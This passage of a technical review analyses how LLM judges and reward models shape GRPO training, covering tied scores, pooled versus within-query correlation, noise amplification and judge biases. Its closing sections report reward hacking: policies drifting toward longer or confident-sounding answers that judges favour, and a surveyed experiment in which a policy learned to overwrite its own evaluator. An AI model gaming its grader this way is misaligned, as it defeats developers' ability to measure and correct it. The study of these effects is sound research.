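A judge that gives nearly everything full marks pushes the reward model's outputs towards 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. With squared-error training, each update to the raw output is proportional to the error times *r*(1−*r*), where *r* is the reward. That factor is about 25 times smaller at a reward of 0.99 than at 0.5, so the reward model learns more slowly about answers it already scores highly.

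### Why ordinary validation can miss the problem

Developers often check a reward model by correlating its scores with reference scores over all answers to all queries. A model can score well on this pooled correlation partly by predicting which queries get high scores on average. Those predictions don't affect the policy update, because each query's average cancels out of the advantages.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separate the two kinds of knowledge within the squared error itself. For *n* answers to one query, let *e<sub>j</sub>* be the error on answer *j* and ē the average error. Then

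$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}$$

The sum on the right measures errors in the score differences between answers, and ē² measures the error in the query's average score. A reward model can greatly lower its total error by learning only these averages.

#### A best-of-four experiment

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how far the two kinds of agreement can differ. Landesberg took 5,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. All the answers came from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters, so none was obviously bad. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

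Across all queries pooled together, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each query's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available values and tied 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same query, while the reference scores tied 16.1%. Among pairs tied in neither set, the two sets of scores ranked the same answer higher 67.6% of the time. These rates are close to those in the example about dropping ties.

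Landesberg then used the judge to pick the best of the four answers. Its picks achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect picks would have made over random choice. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Differences between queries made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares, the pooled correlation splits into two contributions:

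$$0.47\approx\underbrace{0.41}_{\text{query averages}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\times0.27}_{\text{differences within queries}\,\approx\,0.06}$$

If GPT-5 had lost all ability to rank answers to the same query, and nothing else had changed, its pooled correlation would have dropped only from 0.47 to 0.41. Pooled correlation is an even weaker check on a reward model that developers validate against the judge's own scores. A model that predicted each query's average judge score and gave it to all four answers would have a correlation of √0.74, or 0.86, with the judge, even though every advantage computed from its rewards would be zero.

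Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on 500 of the queries. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement that each judge's picks achieved.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-query correlation | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
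| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled figure was higher for every judge, but GPT-5.2 was also good at ranking answers to the same query. A weak within-query signal is therefore common among judges, but not universal. The signal's strength also depends on the queries. On mathematics problems with known answers, where most of the variation is between answers to the same problem, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30.

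The composition of the test set can also hide the fault. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each query, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge ranked the other four answers no better than before.

Landesberg rescaled each judge's scores by fitting order-preserving curves that map them to the reference scores. This improved the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the picks almost unchanged, because such a curve cannot separate two answers with the same score. But the judge sometimes had information that its scores did not show. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it rarely declared a tie and usually agreed with the reference.

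#### How far the experiment applies to training

Landesberg did no training, and his four answers came from three differently configured models, whereas a response group comes from one policy. He also ran a small pilot with four samples from a single model. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-query correlation was 0.29, and the picks achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had 24 queries, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is the same as with the three models.

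He treats a low average judge score as a sign that a query is hard. Among queries where the top answers tied, the best answer beat the judge's pick by 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the average score was below 0.7, and by 0.052 when it was above 0.9. Ties therefore seem to hide larger differences on harder queries, though answers near the top of the scale also have less room to differ. The comparison does not show whether ties are more common on hard queries.

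#### Reward models with the same pattern

Much of the variation in reward models' scores also lies between queries. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings. Differences between queries accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings. Three of the six models were trained only on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between answers to the same query, so it gives a model no information about how one query's average score should compare with another's.

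When a high share of the variance in a reward model's scores is between queries, measures pooled across queries poorly predict which reward model will train a policy best. A reward model with this property isn't necessarily bad for training.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human ratings of four answers to each of 5,239 queries. The first model learned from the full squared error, and the second learned only from the differences within queries. At 1.7 billion parameters, the second model correctly ranked 76.1% of pairs of answers to the same query, compared with 75.3% for the first. But when each model selected the top 30% of answers from the whole collection, the first model's selection had an average rating 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who compared the models by this pooled selection would have chosen the one that was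 slightly worse at ranking answers to the same query.

The difference in ranking was small, and it reversed with training on pairs from HelpSteer2. There the full version ranked 68.1% of pairs correctly and the other version 65.0%. Learning the averages therefore does not necessarily make a model worse at learning the differences.

### A reward model more useful than a prompted judge

Developers can make sure that a reward model's training answers differ in quality, instead of relying on a judge's scores for ordinary answers. *Correct Is Not Enough* describes TraceLift, which takes this approach. The policy is a planner that writes out reasoning for a coding or mathematics problem, and a second, fixed model uses that reasoning to produce the final answer.

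#### Training on deliberately flawed reasoning

The researchers started with 3,000 coding problems and 3,000 grade-school mathematics problems, each with sound reasoning. A language model made several flawed copies of the reasoning for each problem by inserting errors such as a wrong operation, a missing edge case or an arithmetic slip. An LLM judge then scored the reasoning on five criteria and overall. The judge also had access to the final answer or code, unlike the reward model later trained on its scores.

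The resulting labels varied considerably. In the mathematics data, the average score for flawed reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 out of 1, depending on the type of error. The judge often gave flawed reasoning good marks for understanding the problem but low marks for supporting the answer.

The reward model learned from a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{dim}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}+0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$$

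- **𝓛<sub>dim</sub>** trains the model to predict the judge's mark on each criterion, grouped into five levels.
- **𝓛<sub>total</sub>** trains it to predict the judge's overall score. It is a Huber loss, which for errors no larger than 1 is half the squared error. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the squared-error derivation applies.
- **𝓛<sub>rank</sub>** is a Bradley–Terry loss that compares the score *s*<sup>+</sup> of sound reasoning with the score *s*<sup>−</sup> of flawed reasoning for the same problem.

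The ranking term keeps pushing the scores apart throughout training. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1, and even then the ranking loss is still 0.31. The other two terms keep the scores near the judge's marks.

The researchers tested the reward model on 299 unseen mathematics problems. It scored sound reasoning above flawed reasoning in 99.2% of pairs, with average scores of 0.93 for sound reasoning and 0.27 for flawed reasoning. Length does not explain this result, because reasoning with an arithmetic slip was about as long as the sound version, and the reward model still ranked 97.8% of those pairs correctly. But the flaws were of the same kinds as those in its training data, so the test is weak evidence of how well it detects mistakes that a planner makes on its own.

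#### What happened in training

The planner's reward was the average of two numbers. One was the result of running the final code. The other was the reward model's score for the reasoning multiplied by the "uplift", meaning how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate compared with no reasoning. The comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same rubric, in place of the reward model. The table gives average results on four sets of coding tests for planners with 7 billion parameters.

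| Reward used to train the planner | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Code result only | 52.3% |
| Code result, plus prompted judge × uplift | 51.5% |
| Code result, plus reward model × uplift (TraceLift) | 54.9% |
| Code result, plus reward model without uplift | 51.5% |
| Reward model × uplift only | 52.7% |

The prompted judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples, and its mean score was 0.990. If the 27 lower scores fell at random, about 91% of pairs would tie at the top score. When the judge's score is constant, plans are ranked only by their chance of success. The planner trained with this judge did about as well as the one trained on code results alone. The gap between their percentages amounts to 9 of 1,228 test items, which could easily be chance.

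The planner passed 41 more items with the trained reward model than with the prompted judge. That difference is larger, but not overwhelmingly larger, than the 14 to 21 items lost when the researchers estimated uplift by running the second model once or five times instead of three.

The reward model's scores were well separated, but when the researchers added them without multiplying by uplift, the planner did no better than with the saturated judge. They attribute this to reasoning that satisfied the rubric but did not help the second model write correct code.

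#### What the comparison can establish

TraceLift does not contradict the derivations, because its reward model learned from informative labels rather than the nearly constant scores that the prompted judge gave during training. The judge that supplied those labels could see the answers and graded reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, which both make grading easier. The result is evidence that language models can label data for a reward model that distinguishes better reasoning from worse if developers build the comparisons carefully, but it doesn't show that a reward model can recover distinctions missing from its labels.

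The study also does not show how much the reward model's scores vary on the planner's own reasoning. Its detailed validation covers mathematics, while the comparison with the prompted judge covers code. The better coding result is only indirect evidence that the scores were informative on code too.

The 600 samples are pooled across problems, so they show that a small judge's scores can saturate during training, but not that saturation is worse on hard queries. No one independently graded the logged reasoning, so some of the top scores may have been deserved.

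### New questions and stronger answers

A reward model with flat or missing labels on hard queries could still separate answers to them if it applied what it had learned from other data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such learning transfers. They trained language models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. These judges write a verdict instead of a numerical reward, but they too must apply learned distinctions to new material.

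In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues trained three models to judge answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained each model with three methods, once on answers from weaker models and once on answers from stronger ones. They then compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to its training questions with its accuracy on unseen questions. In 17 of 18 cases, accuracy was lower on the unseen questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 percentage points. The largest model lost the most accuracy with each training method.

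All nine judges trained on answers from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, were also less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers were more accurate on those answers than on the weaker ones, so the drop came from the mismatch between training and test answers rather than from stronger answers being harder to judge.

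A reward model faces a similar problem, staleness, as the policy improves. In one set of experiments, Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weaker answers and trained them further on stronger ones, which reduced the drop in accuracy between weak and strong answers. The drop shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one model, from 1.6 to 0.4 for another and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the third.

Most of these losses are modest, so a good part of what the judges learned did carry over. But the conditions were favourable. Singh and colleagues checked the verdicts in their training data against known answers, so the judges learned from correct labels on every question. They also measured accuracy, not the size of reward gaps, and did not separate hard questions from easy ones. Developers who drop tied pairs would depend on this kind of transfer for the queries their judge could not grade. Keeping the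 ties would work against it, since each tie trains the reward model to ignore a difference it might otherwise have recognised.

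## What group-based training does with nearly equal rewards

A reward model trained on a judge's nearly constant scores will rarely give two answers exactly the same reward. It might score each of eight answers to a hard query at either 0.60 or 0.61. With some training algorithms, such a small gap produces a small update, but with GRPO the update is usually as large as if the rewards had been 0 and 1.

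### GRPO's advantage formula

GRPO samples a group of *G* answers to a query and gets a reward *r<sub>i</sub>* for each from the grader. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, write the advantage of answer *i* as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Each answer has a single advantage, which applies to all of its tokens. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, leave out δ and set every advantage to zero when the rewards are all equal, following standard implementations.

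The policy update then maximises, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can push a token's probability, but it takes no account of whether the advantage reflects quality or noise.

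Equal rewards therefore give the policy no training signal. If the rewards differ at all, and δ is negligible, the overall scale of the differences doesn't matter. Making every difference 100 times smaller also makes σ 100 times smaller, so the advantages stay the same.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantage of the seven | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
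| Seven at 0.60, one at 0.61 | 0.0033 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Seven at 0, one at 1 | 0.33 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

A judge and a reward model trained on its scores can therefore affect the policy very differently. If the judge gives all eight answers 6 out of 10, its scores cause no update, but a reward model that scores the same answers between 0.60 and 0.61 causes a full-strength update. That update helps only if the difference of 0.01 reflects quality.

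### When the small differences are noise

Dividing by σ enlarges real differences and errors equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio within a group stays the same. The division does change how much the group counts relative to the other groups in the batch.

Suppose the real differences in quality within a group have a standard deviation of τ, and the grader adds independent errors with a standard deviation of ν. In a large group, the correlation between an answer's advantage and its quality is

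$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}}$$

When ν is 0.03, the correlation is 0.995 for a query with τ of 0.3 and 0.32 for a query with τ of 0.01. GRPO still gives both groups advantages of the same typical size, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the average squared advantage 1 in any group whose rewards are not all equal. Without that division, the first query's advantages would be about ten times larger than the second's, and the more reliable group would dominate the update.

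A prompted judge that samples its reasoning may score the same answer differently on each call, but these random errors partly cancel over many updates. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors depend on features of the answer. If it scores longer answers 0.01 higher for no good reason, GRPO will push the policy towards longer answers whenever the answers are otherwise equal.

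*Correct Is Not Enough* partly attributes the poor result of its prompted judge to this amplification, but does not measure the effect. Even a saturated judge can cause large, unreliable updates. Of this judge's 600 scores, 27 were below the maximum. If those 27 fell at random, 31% of groups of eight would contain at least one. Had the judge's score been the whole reward, those groups would all have caused full-size updates. A single lower score in a group would give that answer an advantage of −2.65, whether the judge had marked it 0.9 or 0.2.

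One clear failure in a group reduces the effect of small differences among the other answers. In an example from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, six answers have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. Their advantages after division by the group's standard deviation are +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56. The gap between the 0.8 and 0.6 answers is therefore 0.76, but it would be 2.86 without the failed answer. Noise thus has the most influence when all the answers in a group get nearly the same score.

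### Which settings weaken the update

Whether nearly equal rewards give a weak update depends on how the algorithm scales them. The table shows the advantage of the one higher-scoring answer in a group of eight.

| Scaling | Rewards 0.60 and 0.61 | Rewards 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by σ | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Divide by σ + 0.0001 | +2.57 | +2.65 |
| Divide by σ + 0.01 | +0.66 | +2.57 |
| Subtract the mean only | +0.009 | +0.875 |
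| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation, if that is 0.3 | +0.03 | +2.92 |
| Round to one decimal place, then divide by σ | 0 | +2.65 |

The added constant, δ, multiplies every advantage by σ/(σ + δ), so the advantages collapse towards zero only if σ is small compared with δ. Chang and colleagues write that they collapse when σ is close to zero, but when σ equals δ, however small both are, the advantages are still half their full size. To know whether the constant suppresses near-ties, a developer has to compare it with the σ of real groups.

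Rounding turns many, but not all, near-ties into exact ties. Rewards of 0.64 and 0.66, for example, become 0.6 and 0.7, and GRPO then gives that difference full weight. Coarser rounding makes such cases rarer but also erases some real differences.

When training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the update shrinks in proportion to the differences between rewards. The simple claim that nearly equal rewards weaken the gradient holds in this setting. Razin and colleagues' proof that low reward variance slows learning also concerns the raw reward, before any division within the group.

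Leaving out GRPO's division keeps the gradients small for queries with nearly equal rewards, but the optimiser can partly undo this. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. If all the queries in training have nearly equal rewards, Adam scales the small gradients back up. Leaving out the division therefore reduces the influence of noisy queries mainly when other queries have larger reward differences.

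### A judge's score combined with another reward

A constant judge score adds no ranking of its own when it multiplies another reward. The proof in *Correct Is Not Enough* concerns TraceLift, whose reward for a reasoning plan is

$$R=\tfrac12X+\tfrac12\,s\,\hat u$$

Here *X* is 1 if the second model succeeds with the plan and 0 if it fails, *s* is the judge's score, and *û* is the estimated uplift. Let *q* be the chance of success with the plan and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance without any plan. If the judge gives every plan the same score *c*, the expected reward is

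$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\tfrac12q+\tfrac12c(q-q_0)=\tfrac12(1+c)\,q-\tfrac12c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The rest is *q* times a positive constant, so the expected reward ranks the plans by their chance of success. The judge's score changes only the scale of the differences, and dividing by the standard deviation of these expected rewards would remove that effect too.

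The product can still be useful because TraceLift runs the second model three more times to estimate *û*. When *c* is 1, the reward averages the original run's result with the success rate of the three extra runs. If the runs are independent and all plans share one estimate of *q*<sub>0</sub>, the extra runs, rather than the judge, reduce the noise relative to the signal by about 42% compared with using *X* alone.

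Multiplication also limits how much a discerning judge can help on hard queries. If the second model always fails, with or without a plan, *X*, *û* and the reward are all zero, whatever score the judge gives. If a plan lowers the chance of success, *û* is negative on average, and a higher score makes the penalty larger.

Adding the judge's score instead of multiplying has the opposite effect. With a reward of ½*X* + ½*s*, σ is about 0.25 when half the plans succeed, so a difference of 0.01 in the judge's scores changes the advantage by 0.02. When all the plans fail, the judge's scores are the only source of variation. If one plan then scores 0.01 higher than seven others, its advantage is 3.02 higher than theirs, about 150 times as large a difference. GRPO thus gives small differences in the judge's scores the most weight on queries the policy always fails. This helps training if the judge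 can recognise partial progress and harms it otherwise.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and low pass rates

With pass-or-fail rewards, the total advantage in a group depends only on the share of answers that pass. If this share is *p*, then μ = *p* and σ = √(*p*(1−*p*)). Leaving out δ, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

There are *Gp* passing answers and *G*(1−*p*) failing ones. Adding up the sizes of their advantages gives

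$$\sum_i|A_i|=Gp\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}+G(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}=2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes this result from earlier work by Dai and colleagues. In a group of eight, the total is 8 when four answers pass, 5.3 when one passes and 0 when none does. Without the division, the total would be 2*Gp*(1−*p*), which gives 4, 1.75 and 0 for the same groups. The division therefore increases the relative weight of groups with few successes, but the total for groups with none is still 0.

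The formula uses the share of passes in the group, not the policy's underlying chance of success. A policy that succeeds one time in fifty will usually fail all eight attempts. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives these totals for groups of eight:

| Chance of success | Groups with no reward-driven update | Average total, with division | Average total, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 7.4 | 3.5 |
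| 10% | 43% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.5% | 96% | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Putting a 2% success rate straight into the formula would give 2.2, nearly three times the true average. With division by the group's standard deviation, these queries receive about a ninth of the total advantage that queries with a 50% success rate do. Their updates come mainly from the one group in seven that contains a success. The success usually gets an advantage of +2.65, while most other groups contribute nothing.

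These bursts make mistaken passes harmful. Suppose a grader accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. At a success rate of 2%, about 71% of the answers it accepts will be wrong, compared with about 5% at a success rate of 50%. When a wrong answer is the only one accepted in its group, GRPO pushes the policy towards it as strongly as it would towards a correct one.

### What remains when the reward term is zero

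Many versions of GRPO subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the starting model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the reward term disappears and only the penalty remains, so the update moves the policy's answers to that query back towards those of the starting model. If training on other queries had improved those answers, this could undo some of the improvement.

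The effect also appears in the best possible policy for a given reward and penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If *r* is the same for every answer to a query, the exponential factor cancels and the best policy for that query is the starting model.

If the rewards vary and β is large, the KL divergence between the starting model and the best policy is roughly Var(*r*)/(2β²). Liu and colleagues show that it becomes 1/(2β²) if each query's rewards are first divided by their standard deviation, σ, so the size of the original differences no longer matters. For a given query, dividing the rewards by σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ. In the example with rewards of 0.60 and 0.61, that makes the penalty about 300 times weaker relative to the reward. The penalty can therefore have almost no effect on the policy when rewards are nearly equal, even though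 it is the only influence when they are exactly equal.

The penalty is optional, and the GRPO objective that Chang and colleagues write out does not include one, so a uniform group adds nothing to its gradient. The group still counts in the average over queries. If 39% of groups are uniform, the average update is 39% smaller than if all groups were like the non-uniform ones. The policy's answers to a uniform group's query can still change, because updates from other queries alter the same parameters.

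### What to measure during training

Two measures count exact ties. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have equal rewards, averaged over groups. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. The group with six rewards of 0.8 has a tie rate of 15/28, or 53.6%, but isn't uniform. *SCOPE-RL* uses the share of queries whose rewards have non-zero variance, which is 1 minus the uniform-group rate if each query has one group.

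If *T* is the tie rate and *U* the uniform-group rate, the tie rate among the remaining groups is

$$\frac{T-U}{1-U}$$

This separates queries that provide no training signal from those on which the grader makes only some distinctions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports tie rates of 26% to 69% and uniform-group rates of 3% to 39% for graders that check answers against rubrics with true-or-false verdicts. The table shows how two procedural changes affected training for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The last column shows the average rubric score that a stronger grader gave the policy on test questions from the training collection.

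| Subject, judge and procedure | Tie rate | Uniform groups | Tie rate in other groups | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B, critique before verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 30% | 0.321 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B, verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 50% | 0.323 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B, one criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 24% | 0.516 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B, all criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 45% | 0.494 |

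A high tie rate is a reason to investigate a grader, but it doesn't prove that training will fail. In medicine, the tie rate doubled and the policy did no worse, which may be because some of the lost distinctions were noise or because the remaining groups were enough. In science, the policy's score fell, but the extra ties may not be the cause, since putting all the criteria in one call also generally made judges less accurate. The tie rates also come from the first 80 steps of a single run, while the scores are averages over repeated runs.

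Both measures can miss the problem when the grader is a reward model. Its outputs are continuous, so exact ties are rare and both rates may be close to zero even when every difference in reward is meaningless. The within-group standard deviation shows how small the differences are, and comparing it with the grader's noise shows whether they are meaningful.

To estimate the noise of a prompted judge, developers can have it score the same answers several times. If ν is the typical standard deviation of repeated scores for one answer, and *S* is the typical standard deviation among answers in a group, then the share of the variance that is repeatable is about

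$$1-\frac{\nu^2}{S^2}$$

For this estimate, *S*² should be the sample variance, which divides by *G* − 1. If *S* is 0.04 and ν is 0.03, about 44% of the variance is repeatable. If ν is as large as *S*, none of the variance is repeatable.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures repeatability for individual criteria. The judge checks each criterion five times, and the agreement rate is the average over the ten pairs of verdicts. If the agreement rate is *a* and the rubric has *K* equally weighted criteria with independent errors, the noise in the total reward is

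$$\nu=\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{2K}}$$

Even a judge that agrees with itself 90% of the time on a rubric of ten criteria has a noise level of 0.07, which is large enough to hide small differences in quality.

Developers can estimate the noise in a reward model's scores by rescoring an answer after changes that shouldn't affect its quality, such as rewording a sentence, or by training several reward models on different samples of the labels and comparing their scores. If an answer's score varies by more than the usual gap between different answers' scores, GRPO is probably amplifying noise. Scoring the same answer repeatedly doesn't work for a deterministic reward model, because the score is the same each time.

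*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero. It also lists the code that extracts the final answer, since a faulty extractor can make correct answers look like failures.

Developers need all these measurements separately for easy and hard queries. If one query in ten were hard, and half the groups for hard queries were uniform compared with 2% for the rest, the overall uniform-group rate would be only 6.8%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* breaks its rates down by judge, policy and subject but not by difficulty. Sorting queries by a verified pass rate or another independent measure is better than using the grader's own average score, which a lenient judge can inflate on hard queries.

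## What policies learn where the grader cannot tell answers apart

When a grader cannot tell apart a policy's answers to a hard query, training may leave the policy's behaviour on that query unchanged. The behaviour may also drift because of noise or updates from easier queries. Or the policy may learn to produce whatever the grader happens to score higher, such as longer answers.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stop the policy from improving or ruin it.

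### Random errors

Suppose a pass-or-fail grader accepts a share ρ<sup>+</sup> of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ<sup>−</sup> of correct ones, and its errors are otherwise random. A wrong answer then earns ρ<sup>+</sup> on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ<sup>−</sup>, so the average advantage of being correct is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If training subtracts only the group's mean reward, the policy learns in the right direction but at a rate scaled by *J*.

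*J* is zero both for a grader that accepts every answer and for one that accepts each answer with 50% probability, but only the tendency to accept at random changes the policy under GRPO. When every answer is accepted, all the rewards in a group are equal and there is no update. Random grading gives a group of eight answers unequal rewards 99% of the time, so the policy receives full-size updates in random directions.

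Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader's verdicts were reversed on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were accurate. When half the verdicts were reversed, *J* was zero and the policy did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, where *J* is still 0.4, so the formula does not predict the outcome for every model.

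Hard problems can have a much lower *J* than easy ones. The survey reports a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. That limits *J* to 0.51 on the hardest problems even if the grader never accepts a wrong answer. The measurement did not involve training, so the effect of this lower *J* on a policy is unknown.

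### Drift without better answers

Random updates can greatly change a policy's test results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer competition.

Researchers disagree about why scores rose. Clipping may favour the solution styles the model already uses most. Or the model may have seen the test problems in training, since it could reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. Either way, a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the grader gave useful information.

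Training can also make a policy give its most likely answers more often without improving them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's grade-school problems, with rewards from LLM judges that could not see the correct answers. After 50 steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy on new problems rose by 23 points when its answers were randomly sampled, but by only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when it always chose the most likely next token. Early training on an answer key had the same effect, so the effect is not specific to faulty judges.

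Sharpening helps when the policy's usual answer is right. On a query the policy mostly fails, the usual answer is often wrong, and sharpening would then make correct answers even rarer. This is a prediction, because Wang does not report results by problem.

A KL penalty can keep a model's behaviour close to where it started. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". With a lenient judge and a KL penalty, the models' scores on new questions changed by at most one point out of 100 in all six combinations of model and dataset. Without the penalty, each run changed between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions. In two runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by half.

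### How bias fills the gap

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$s(x,y)=q(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here *q* is the true quality of answer *y* to query *x*, *B* is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. If the noise is independent of the other two parts, the variance of the scores within a response group is

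$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,B)$$

Suppose a judge's bias toward longer answers shifts its scores with a standard deviation of 0.03 within a group, noise shifts them with a standard deviation of 0.01, and length is unrelated to quality. The table shows how strongly the answers' advantages then correlate with quality and with length in a large group.

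| Standard deviation of quality | Correlation of advantage with quality | Correlation of advantage with length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The judge favors longer answers equally in both rows. This bias dominates in the second row because the answers hardly differ in quality, or because the judge hardly detects the differences. GRPO then scales the small reward differences up to the usual size, so the policy mainly learns to write longer answers.

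Early work on LLM judges found evidence that they fall back on irrelevant features when answers are close. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, including some pairs that even people could not tell apart. The order of the answers strongly influenced all the judges, and most favoured the first. The paper also used the term "verbosity bias" for the preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate.

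Style may mislead judges in mathematics too. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The judges did better when the correct answer came from the more capable of the two models, and the gap between the models' abilities explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. The researchers suspect that capable models write more convincingly, even when they are wrong.

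#### Why biases pay more on queries the policy fails

A pass-or-fail example shows why a policy has more to gain from a judge's bias on hard queries. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability *p*, and the judge accepts every correct answer. It also accepts a share *f* of wrong answers if they have some feature, such as a confident tone, and rejects all other wrong answers. If the feature doesn't affect correctness, adding it raises the chance of acceptance by

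$$\big[p+(1-p)f\big]-p=(1-p)f$$

With *f* at 0.8, the gain is 0.08 when the policy's success rate *p* is 0.9, and 0.78 when *p* is 0.02. If the feature replaces a real attempt at the problem, so that the answer is always wrong, the gain is *f* − *p*, which is −0.1 on the first query and still 0.78 on the second. A trick that lowers the policy's reward on easy queries can therefore raise it substantially on hard ones.

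The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes some support for this. It describes an experiment in which a policy could overwrite its own evaluator and learned to do so most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better.

### Training with a known bias

In most training runs, nobody can observe true quality or separate one bias from another. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to the reward. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric, and the researchers used this "clean" score as their measure of quality. A second copy of the model checked for a particular feature, and answers with that feature received a bonus of 0.5. The researchers counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, so the bonus was as large as the threshold for success.

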